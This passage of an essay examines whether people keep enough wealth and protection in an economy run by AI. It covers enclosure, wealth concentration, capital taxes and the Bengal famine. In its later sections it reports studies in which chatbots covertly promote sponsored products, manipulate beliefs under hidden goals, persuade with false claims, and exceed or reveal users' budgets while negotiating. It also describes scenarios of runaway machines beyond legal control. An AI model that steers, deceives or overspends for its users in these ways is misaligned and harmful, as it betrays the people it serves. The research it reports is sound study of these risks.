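English landowners legally took a great deal from their poorer neighbours while respecting one another's property. For centuries villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel on common land. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, which turned roughly a fifth of England from common fields and pastures into private plots.

An enclosure usually needed the consent of those who owned most of the land, often three-quarters or more of it by value, so a few large owners could outvote a village of small ones. Commissioners then divided the land among people with recognised legal claims. A cottager who had always kept a cow on the common without a legal right to do so often received nothing. Small owners received plots but had to pay for fences and a share of the legal costs, and many sold.

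The landowners in Parliament had little reason to fear that taking the commons would endanger their own estates, although Hanson's reasoning implies they should have feared it. The acts distinguished between legal title, which the landowners had, and customary use. Their own property remained secure throughout.

Enclosure compensated people whose claims the law recognised, so human owners with full legal title might do better than the cottagers. But title protects an owner only as long as lawmakers recognise it. Under English coverture, a married woman's earnings and movable goods belonged to her husband, and American slaves could not legally own anything. Both systems lasted for generations while the men who benefited could rely on contracts with one another. AIs could likewise need dependable law among themselves without needing it to cover people.

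### Who owns enough to retire

Even if AIs respected everyone's property rights, people would need enough property to live on. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares, even indirectly through funds. Ownership of listed shares was very uneven in 2023.

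| American households by wealth | Portion of listed shares they own |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

By these figures, an average household in the top 1 percent owns about 2,700 times as much stock as an average household in the bottom half.

About half the wealth of poorer Americans is in their homes, which would probably gain little value from automation because an ageing suburban house isn't useful for robotic manufacturing. Land might become valuable, but it is a small part of what most houses are worth. A typical American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

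Wealth is more concentrated than income in every country and period with records, so the problem extends beyond the United States. Poor countries would also lose a way to grow if machines no longer needed workers, because many of them grew quickly by importing machines that made their plentiful workers more productive. Natural resources could help a few countries, but they account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

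### When rents rise faster than savings

Someone with substantial savings could still find it harder to pay for land and energy over time. Suppose a person has $1 million earning 10 percent a year and spends 4 percent of their holdings each year. Their holdings and spending then both grow by 6 percent a year, but the rents of land and energy rise by 8 percent.

| Years from now | Holdings | Yearly spending | Land and energy this buys, compared with today |
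|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $40,000 | 100% |
| 37 | $8.6 million | $345,000 | 50% |
| 100 | $339 million | $13.6 million | 15% |

The amount of land and energy the person can buy is multiplied by 1.06/1.08 each year, so it halves in about 37 years. Over the same period, the amount they can buy of anything whose price stays the same grows more than eightfold. To keep up with rents, they would have to spend only 2 percent of their holdings a year, which means living on $20,000 at the start.

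People who own the land they live on, and the means to power it, largely escape this problem. So does everyone else if rents rise by less than 6 percent a year. Trammell and Patel give some reason for optimism, since the share of income going to resources has stayed low and shows few signs of recovering. But they expect it to approach 100 percent eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Even a rise from 5 to 50 percent would make rents ten times higher relative to total output.

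Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, similarly argues that if food stays scarce, a tiny share of income may buy very little of it, even in an enormously rich economy. He is responding to the claim that such a share would be a fortune. He cites recent famines in which demand for biofuel competed with demand for food.

Pueyo also doubts that companies would keep paying their owners. For example, if two companies each earn 10 percent of their value a year, one that pays out 4 percent grows by 6 percent, while one that keeps all its earnings grows by 10 percent. If they start at the same size, the second is almost four times as large as the first after 37 years. Its shareholders could still profit by selling some of their shares. But Pueyo imagines companies that have no real owners, or that belong only to other companies, and he expects these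 to win if the law does little to restrain competition.

### Whether people would keep their share

People could also fall behind by owning the wrong assets. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares a future humanity living on its capital to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and industrialists who had started with little overtook the aristocrats.

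An aristocrat could in theory have bought a share of every new business. Index funds, which hold shares in many companies, make that easier today, but most cover established companies and miss the start-ups where much of the growth occurs. Founders of those start-ups can also keep a large part of the gains because outsiders don't know what the business is worth. If AIs understood new industries better than people did, AIs would be the ones to benefit.

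Readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families that kept their titles and wealth. The objection still matters because losing a dominant position is different from becoming poor. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls a nonviolent loss of wealth, status and influence "peaceful human disempowerment" and distinguishes it sharply from a violent takeover. People could own a shrinking share of the world and still live well, as Hanson hoped, unless land and energy became too expensive for them.

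A more serious objection is that industrialists worked for themselves, while AIs might work faithfully for their owners. If the aristocrats had owned 90 percent of the capital and 90 percent of the industrialists had worked loyally for them, they would probably have kept their power. So if AIs reliably do what their owners want, human ownership is much more likely to last, though the owners may be few.

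### Would a few owners end up with everything?

Trammell and Patel expect inequality among people to keep growing even if AIs own nothing. In the past, the growth of capital tended to limit itself, because extra equipment earned less and less and made workers more valuable. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. Once machines no longer need workers, extra machines stay useful, and the people who save the most grow ever richer relative to everyone else.

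The rich tend to save more of their income and have access to better investments. Private companies, whose shares most people cannot buy, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at something like 0.95. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

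Their forecast is about shares of income and does not imply that most people would be destitute. They add that people might still work under what they call full automation, and that wages might even be very high.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise, perhaps to 70 percent, but considers a rise to 100 percent an extreme case. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or capital must keep growing faster than labour income forever. Capital can keep growing that fast only if investors earn enough on every additional machine, however many already exist. A shortage of land could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, by making machines obsolete. Suppose a machine earns 30 percent of its price each year, and investors want at least 4 percent after subtracting its loss in value. If the machine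 loses 10 percent of its value a year, they keep investing. If it loses 30 percent, as AI chips do by one estimate that Trammell and Patel cite, they earn nothing and stop investing.

This is a good argument about the transition. It is weaker for AGI, which comes close to the perfect substitute that Economic Forces mostly sets aside. And a limit on the growth of capital would not by itself give people without property a decent income. In *Dos Capital*, another response to the essay, Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that may be false. One such assumption here is that people will keep owning the machines.

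### Taxing capital and spreading ownership

Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a grant to every baby. They think some of the usual objections to such taxes would weaken, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to resent inherited fortunes more than earned ones.

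Economic Forces replies that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as they still earned wages. In the earlier example of a worker who earns half of √*k* with *k* units of tools, investors who want a 10 percent return provide 25 units, so the wage is 2.5. If a tax takes half the return, the tools have to earn 20 percent before tax. Investors then provide only 6.25 units, and the wage falls to 1.25. The tax raises 0.625 per worker, so even a worker who received all of it would have 1.875, less than before the tax.

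Someone without a wage has no such loss to fear and gains from any payment. The same tax can therefore be harmful while machines still raise wages but become necessary once they have replaced workers. A government would have to judge when that change had happened, which could be hard if wages rose for years before collapsing.

Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5 percent, and within a year if it is 100 percent. Robot factories would not need local workers, so they could move almost anywhere, including to the open sea or space. A country that refused to join a global tax might soon outgrow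 the rest of the world and become too strong to punish.

In a January 2026 addition, Trammell and Patel consider a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally. In a simple model of an automated economy, the tax would not discourage saving, and everyone would have an income. But ownership would still become concentrated, which they want to prevent because they think it would also concentrate power.

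They discuss several ways to spread ownership. Governments could let banks invest small savers' deposits more boldly, or encourage fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. A minimum spending rate would slow the growth of the biggest fortunes, and a maximum rate would stop poorer people from using up capital their descendants would need. They also mention a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, which governments would regulate like utilities. Share sales alone would not help the quarter of Americans with no wealth, so governments would have to give them shares or the money to buy some.

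Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it abroad. Trammell and Patel think such a tax would be too small to limit inequality, since it cannot raise more than the land and other resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income. But it could do a lot to prevent poverty. If output per person grew a hundredfold and that share stayed the same, dividing it equally would give everyone five times today's average income. The payment would also rise with rents, so each person could afford to rent an equal share of all the land taxed, however expensive it became. This would solve the problem in the rent example, unless the recipients included AIs. If 100 trillion AIs shared the payments equally with 10 billion people, each person would get about 10,000 times less.

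Hans Moravec's tax on robots' output would work in a similar way. He told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that the state could pay pensions to workers displaced by machines, starting with the oldest, and lower the retirement age until it reached birth. He wanted laws requiring manufacturers to build obedience into robots. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that law-abiding robot companies would have to suppress rogue ones, by force if necessary. According to *The Futurist* (1999), he thought people in such a world might come to resemble pets or animals in a nature reserve.

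Any of these taxes requires a government that can make the owners of machines pay, even when the economy no longer needs workers. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power through their ability to do damage, for instance with biological weapons, though they hope this ability would never be great enough to devastate the world. One reader pointed out that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state that feared these weapons would also have a reason to keep its human population small and closely watched.

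Moravec saw a danger beyond any government's reach. In another of Elon University's excerpts from the interview, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research machines in space with nobody in charge. They become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and turn whatever material they find into more machines. They owe no taxes and need no courts, so the retired population on Earth has no legal power over them.

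## How people can be harmed while their property rights are respected

Even AIs that always obeyed property law, unlike Moravec's runaway machines, could do people great harm. What people had to sell might no longer buy enough food, or they might sign away their property in deals they misunderstood. They could also lose things that property law barely covers, such as clean air, a stable climate and a say in politics.

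### When what people sell no longer buys food

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) explains how people can starve without anyone robbing them. In his account, a person's entitlements are the combinations of goods they can lawfully obtain. These depend on what the person owns, including the ability to work, on what they can get for it by trading or producing, and on taxes and state benefits. If none of these combinations contains enough food, the person starves unless somebody gives them some.

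For someone who lives by selling one thing, the most food they can obtain is

*F* = *q* × *p* / *f*

where *q* is the amount they sell, *p* is its price and *f* is the price of food. A barber can keep all his property and cut as much hair as ever, and still go hungry because *f* has risen.

Sen's main example is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. An official inquiry put the deaths at about 1.5 million, but Sen argues that the inquiry's own method gives about 3 million. Records from Birbhum district show what happened to unskilled farm labourers.

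| | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of 1 kg of rice (rupees) | Rice a day's wage bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.5 kg |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.9 kg |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.6 kg |
| January 1944 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.6 kg |

Between December 1941 and May 1943, wages rose by about a third, but they bought only a quarter as much rice. By then a day's pay bought roughly the calories one adult needs, leaving almost nothing for a family.

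Sen calls this a "boom famine". The government paid for military construction partly by printing money, so people who earned money from the war economy could spend more on food. Employers and the government also guaranteed supplies to more than a million workers in Calcutta and their dependants. Then farmers and traders held back rice because they expected prices to rise further. Labourers had lost nothing they owned, but other people could now outbid them for food. Some died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was protecting. In Sen's view, the law was working as designed, since these labourers had no legal right to the food.

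The deaths followed the same pattern. A survey of five villages in the hard-hit Faridpur district recorded how many families became destitute and how many of those were "wiped off".

| Occupation | Became destitute | "Wiped off" in 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural labourers | 52% | 40% |
| Artisans | 35% | 10% |
| Peasants and share-croppers | 18% | 6% |
| All families | 29% | 15% |

A share-cropper might own no more than a labourer, but he was paid with part of the harvest and could eat it whatever rice cost. A larger survey of 386 villages found lower rates of destitution, but the rate was again much higher among labourers than among peasants. Fishermen fared worst in that survey, partly because the government had removed many boats in case the Japanese invaded, so changing prices don't fully explain their destitution.

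Osmani, in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, credits Sen with challenging the popular belief that famine means a shortage of food. The official inquiry into the 1943 Bengal famine had blamed a shortage. Japan had occupied Burma and cut off its rice exports, and a cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged Bengal's winter crop. Sen accepts that these events happened but calculates that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After allowing for wheat imports and population growth, he finds that the grain supply per person was still about 9 percent higher than in 1941.

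These figures are weakest on how much rice people had in store at the start of the year, which nobody had measured. Sen infers from earlier harvests that stocks were not unusually low. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir objected that yearly totals can hide a severe shortage between April and October. Sen replied that food was short for some people and not for others, as his theory predicts. Bowbrick (2020), a far more hostile critic, writes in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* that economists and statisticians have repeatedly refuted Sen's account. *The Bengal Famine*, on Bowbrick's website, stresses the damaged crops and reports that rural prices doubled within a month of the winter harvest. Either a real shortage or hoarding would explain that increase.

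A larger shortage would help explain why rice became so expensive, but not why labourers' families disappeared at nearly seven times the rate of peasants' families. The size of the shortage matters more for the remedy. If there is enough food, poor people who receive money can buy it. If there isn't, the money pushes the price up again and someone else goes hungry, so the government has to import food or ration it.

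An AI economy that bid up the price of land and energy could reduce people's buying power, as the war boom did in Bengal. Labourers there regained some of their buying power within a year, after good harvests. If AI held down people's wages, they might not see a similar recovery.

### Trades that leave people worse off

Hunger also drove people to sell what they would need later. *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, on the same website, cites an estimate that 1.6 million of Bengal's 10.2 million rural families sold or mortgaged land, and 1.1 million sold the cattle that pulled their ploughs. These families probably knew what they were giving up but had no better choice. Other people are harmed by trades they could easily have refused, because they misjudge what they are getting.

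Economists usually take a voluntary purchase as a sign that the buyer gains. Someone who pays $50 for a coat must expect it to be worth at least $50 to them. If it soon falls apart and is worth only $20 to them, they have lost $30 in a trade they freely chose. A seller that can raise the buyer's expectations by talking has less need to improve the coat.

Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a series of trades could leave people with almost nothing, even if each loss were small. Someone who loses 5 percent of their wealth in every deal has about half of it left after 14 deals and 1 percent after 90.

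They also note that anyone whose choices break certain rules of consistency can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers a city flat to a seaside house, the seaside house to a farm, and the farm to the city flat. A dealer can charge this person a fee for each of three swaps, leaving them with the home they started with and less money. Few people have preferences this odd, but people do choose differently when someone describes the same options differently, and an AI that knew a customer well could exploit that.

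Addiction can harm even a buyer who understands the deal. Suppose an addict would pay $20 to avoid a day of withdrawal, and a $15 dose would only restore them to normal. Buying the dose leaves them $5 better off than going without, so they buy it every day. Yet they are $15 a day worse off than if they had never started.

AI might also change what people want. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that AGIs could become better at changing human values than people are at changing theirs, and could spread values that gave AGIs more power. Pueyo expects companies to do something similar. He cites evidence that advertising leads people to work longer hours for lower wages to consume more, and he imagines AI strengthening this effect until people are addicted to both consumption and work. If such people were satisfied with their bargains, that would be poor evidence that the bargains had done them good.

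### How well AI persuades

The experiment closest to ordinary shopping is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers picked a fifth of an e-book catalogue at random to be "sponsored", then asked 2,012 people to choose a book from the catalogue.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
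| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The labels' effect was small enough to be due to chance. When the chatbot promoted books without a warning, fewer than one person in four noticed any bias.

The buyers were not obviously worse off. They could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the promotion, the share who kept their books was only about 5 percentage points lower. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. The experiment shows that AI can steer a purchase without the buyer noticing, but it did not test how bad a product AI could sell this way.

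AI can also be more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. AI shifted people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on average on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters shifted it by about 8. In another test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years, increased donations by 7 pence.

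The advantage seems to come from how much information AI supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

AI's effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But someone who had signed a contract in the meantime would still be bound by it.

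*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Most of the 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and the rest served as advisers. Before deciding, some people talked with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. Unlike the AI in the £1 experiment, which was a fundraiser, this one was an adviser, and people may also be harder to sway when more money is at stake.

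Persuasion can improve a decision when it relies on good evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reserve "manipulation" for influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. They instructed some versions to use manipulative tactics and gave others a hidden goal without that instruction. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a regulator could not estimate the harm just by counting those tactics.

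### When one side has the better AI

People may soon leave much of their bargaining to AI, and the quality of that AI will affect the price. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models by having them haggle over real cars, electronics and homes. Against a strong seller, buyers with a weak model paid up to about 2 percent more than buyers with a strong one. Sellers with a weak model received 9.5 percent less on average from a strong buyer. Some models also went over their users' budgets, the worst in about 12 percent of cases, and some buyers' models revealed their users' budgets and then agreed to pay more than the list price.

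In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI models trade their belongings for them. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling a model to bargain hard made no clear difference.

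Haiku's users got worse terms, but they may still have gained by trading. Someone who values an old bicycle at $10 is better off selling it for $38. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures a more dangerous failure, in which one side accepts a contract that loses it money. Such contracts made up 22.4 percent of agreements in the weakest group of models, 0.6 percent in a middle group and none in the strongest.

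An AI may therefore be able to save its user from ruin even if it is less capable than its opponent, as long as it can recognise a losing deal and refuse it. Recognising one is much easier in a supply-chain exercise, where the profit on a contract can be calculated, than when someone is choosing a medical treatment or a thirty-year loan.

### Damage that no price covers

People can also be harmed by deals they have no part in. Suppose a factory makes goods worth $100 from fuel and materials that cost $60, while its smoke does $70 of damage to the neighbours' health. The owners gain $40, so they run the factory, although the owners and neighbours together are $30 worse off. Unlike the fuel, the air has no owner who can charge them for using it.

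AI could increase such damage just by making the economy much bigger. Pueyo warns that companies might expand so much that they did more harm in total, even if they used resources extremely efficiently. Clean energy would not entirely solve this, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which can warm the planet without any company touching anyone else's property. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by 10 percent a year, it would be 60 times higher after 43 years. By a rough calculation, even if all that energy came from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would then warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air does today.

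Bargaining sometimes works, as Ronald Coase argued. Suppose the factory's smoke harms only one neighbour, and a $30 filter would stop it. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter to avoid paying $70 in compensation. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can offer it between $30 and $70 to install one. The factory installs the filter in both cases, but the neighbour is much better off with the right to clean air.

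If instead a million people each lost $70 and the filter cost $30 million, they would all gain by paying $30 each. But each would gain more by letting the others pay, so the deal would probably fail. Bargaining over the climate is harder still, because it affects billions of people, many of whom have not been born.

Liability law can replace a bargain by making polluters pay for the damage they cause, but only if victims can show who harmed them and a court can collect the money. If courts hold the factory liable in only one case in ten, it expects to pay $7 for $70 of damage, which is less than the filter costs. Courts would have to award ten times the damage to change its decision. A company with $1 million has little reason to spend much on preventing a $1 billion disaster, because it cannot lose more than it has. Governments can require insurance, or they can tax emissions so that nobody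 has to trace each illness to a particular chimney. But they must be able to make the polluter pay, which may be impossible if the polluter is an AI stronger than the state.

Political influence is even harder to defend in court. Suppose a million voters could each sell their vote for $10. A single vote almost never decides an election, so each seller would give up very little. But a buyer could get a majority for about $5 million and then pass a law that cost every voter $1,000. Laws against selling votes prevent this, but persuading voters is legal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader.

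AI could give more influence to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and campaigns compete with richer rivals. If influence does become more concentrated, those who gain it could weaken the laws that protect everyone else.

### What it would take to protect people

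Consumer protection law could ban some products and sales tactics and require sellers to disclose their interests. Disclosure seems to do little by itself, judging by the "Sponsored" labels. A limit on how fast AI may talk looks more promising. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to about 50 words every minute and a half, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. A right to cancel would help if the persuasion wore off before the right expired, but the follow-up came months later, so it doesn't measure how much the persuasion had faded in the first two weeks.

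Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". A long series of small losses might never reach that threshold. Because buyers notice so little, inspectors would also need to see the instructions and records of the seller's AI.

A trust protects people without relying on their judgement. A trustee holds the property and pays out the income, so a bad deal can cost someone this year's income but not the capital. Courts would also have to refuse to enforce contracts that sell future income, or an AI could buy fifty years of payments at once. A guardian, who makes decisions for someone as a parent does for a child, could go further and turn down addictive goods. Both arrangements take away some freedom, including the freedom to make good deals. They also require trustees and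 guardians who understand what they are managing and whom an AI cannot bribe or persuade.

The form of the payments also matters. When the price of rice rose more than fivefold in Bengal, a fixed sum of money would have protected people poorly, whereas a share of the crop protected many sharecroppers. Sen attributes the absence of famine in rich countries to social security, not to their average wealth. To protect people, such benefits have to rise with the price of food.

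AI advisers could make up for what people don't understand while leaving the decisions to them. But an adviser would have to be loyal, and users can't easily tell whether it is. All five models that Salvi and colleagues tested promoted sponsored books when told to.

An adviser can mislead people without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks only about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. The customer answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends that product, even though the customer cares more about something the assistant didn't ask about. In simulated tests, a mild instruction to favour the sponsor had no effect, so this kind of bias may take deliberate effort. Users could reduce the incentive to mislead them by paying for their own advisers, and the law could require advisers to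 serve only the user. Independent testers would still have to look for hidden instructions.

The adviser must also be capable enough. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to guarantee everyone a basic AI agent, or to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. The paper warns that a solution will not be easy, but also predicts that such agents will give people more power against online platforms. A basic agent might be able to turn down a ruinous deal, but a household might need an agent as good as the company's to get better terms, and the company can spend far more on its agent. Even good advice is of limited use to someone with no alternative, as in Bengal, where it could not have made a day's work buy more rice.

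Competition among AIs could protect buyers if rivals gained by exposing one another's bad deals. A rival that showed a customer that the $50 coat would fall apart could win the sale. This would require that buyers could compare offers and switch sellers, and that the sellers didn't collude. However, sellers may find it more profitable to copy a successful trick than to expose it, and competition between sellers of an addictive drug mainly makes the drug cheaper. Competition can also make pollution worse unless the law binds every producer. A factory that pays $30 for a filter has to charge more than one that doesn't, and customers who live far from the smoke will buy from the dirtier factory.
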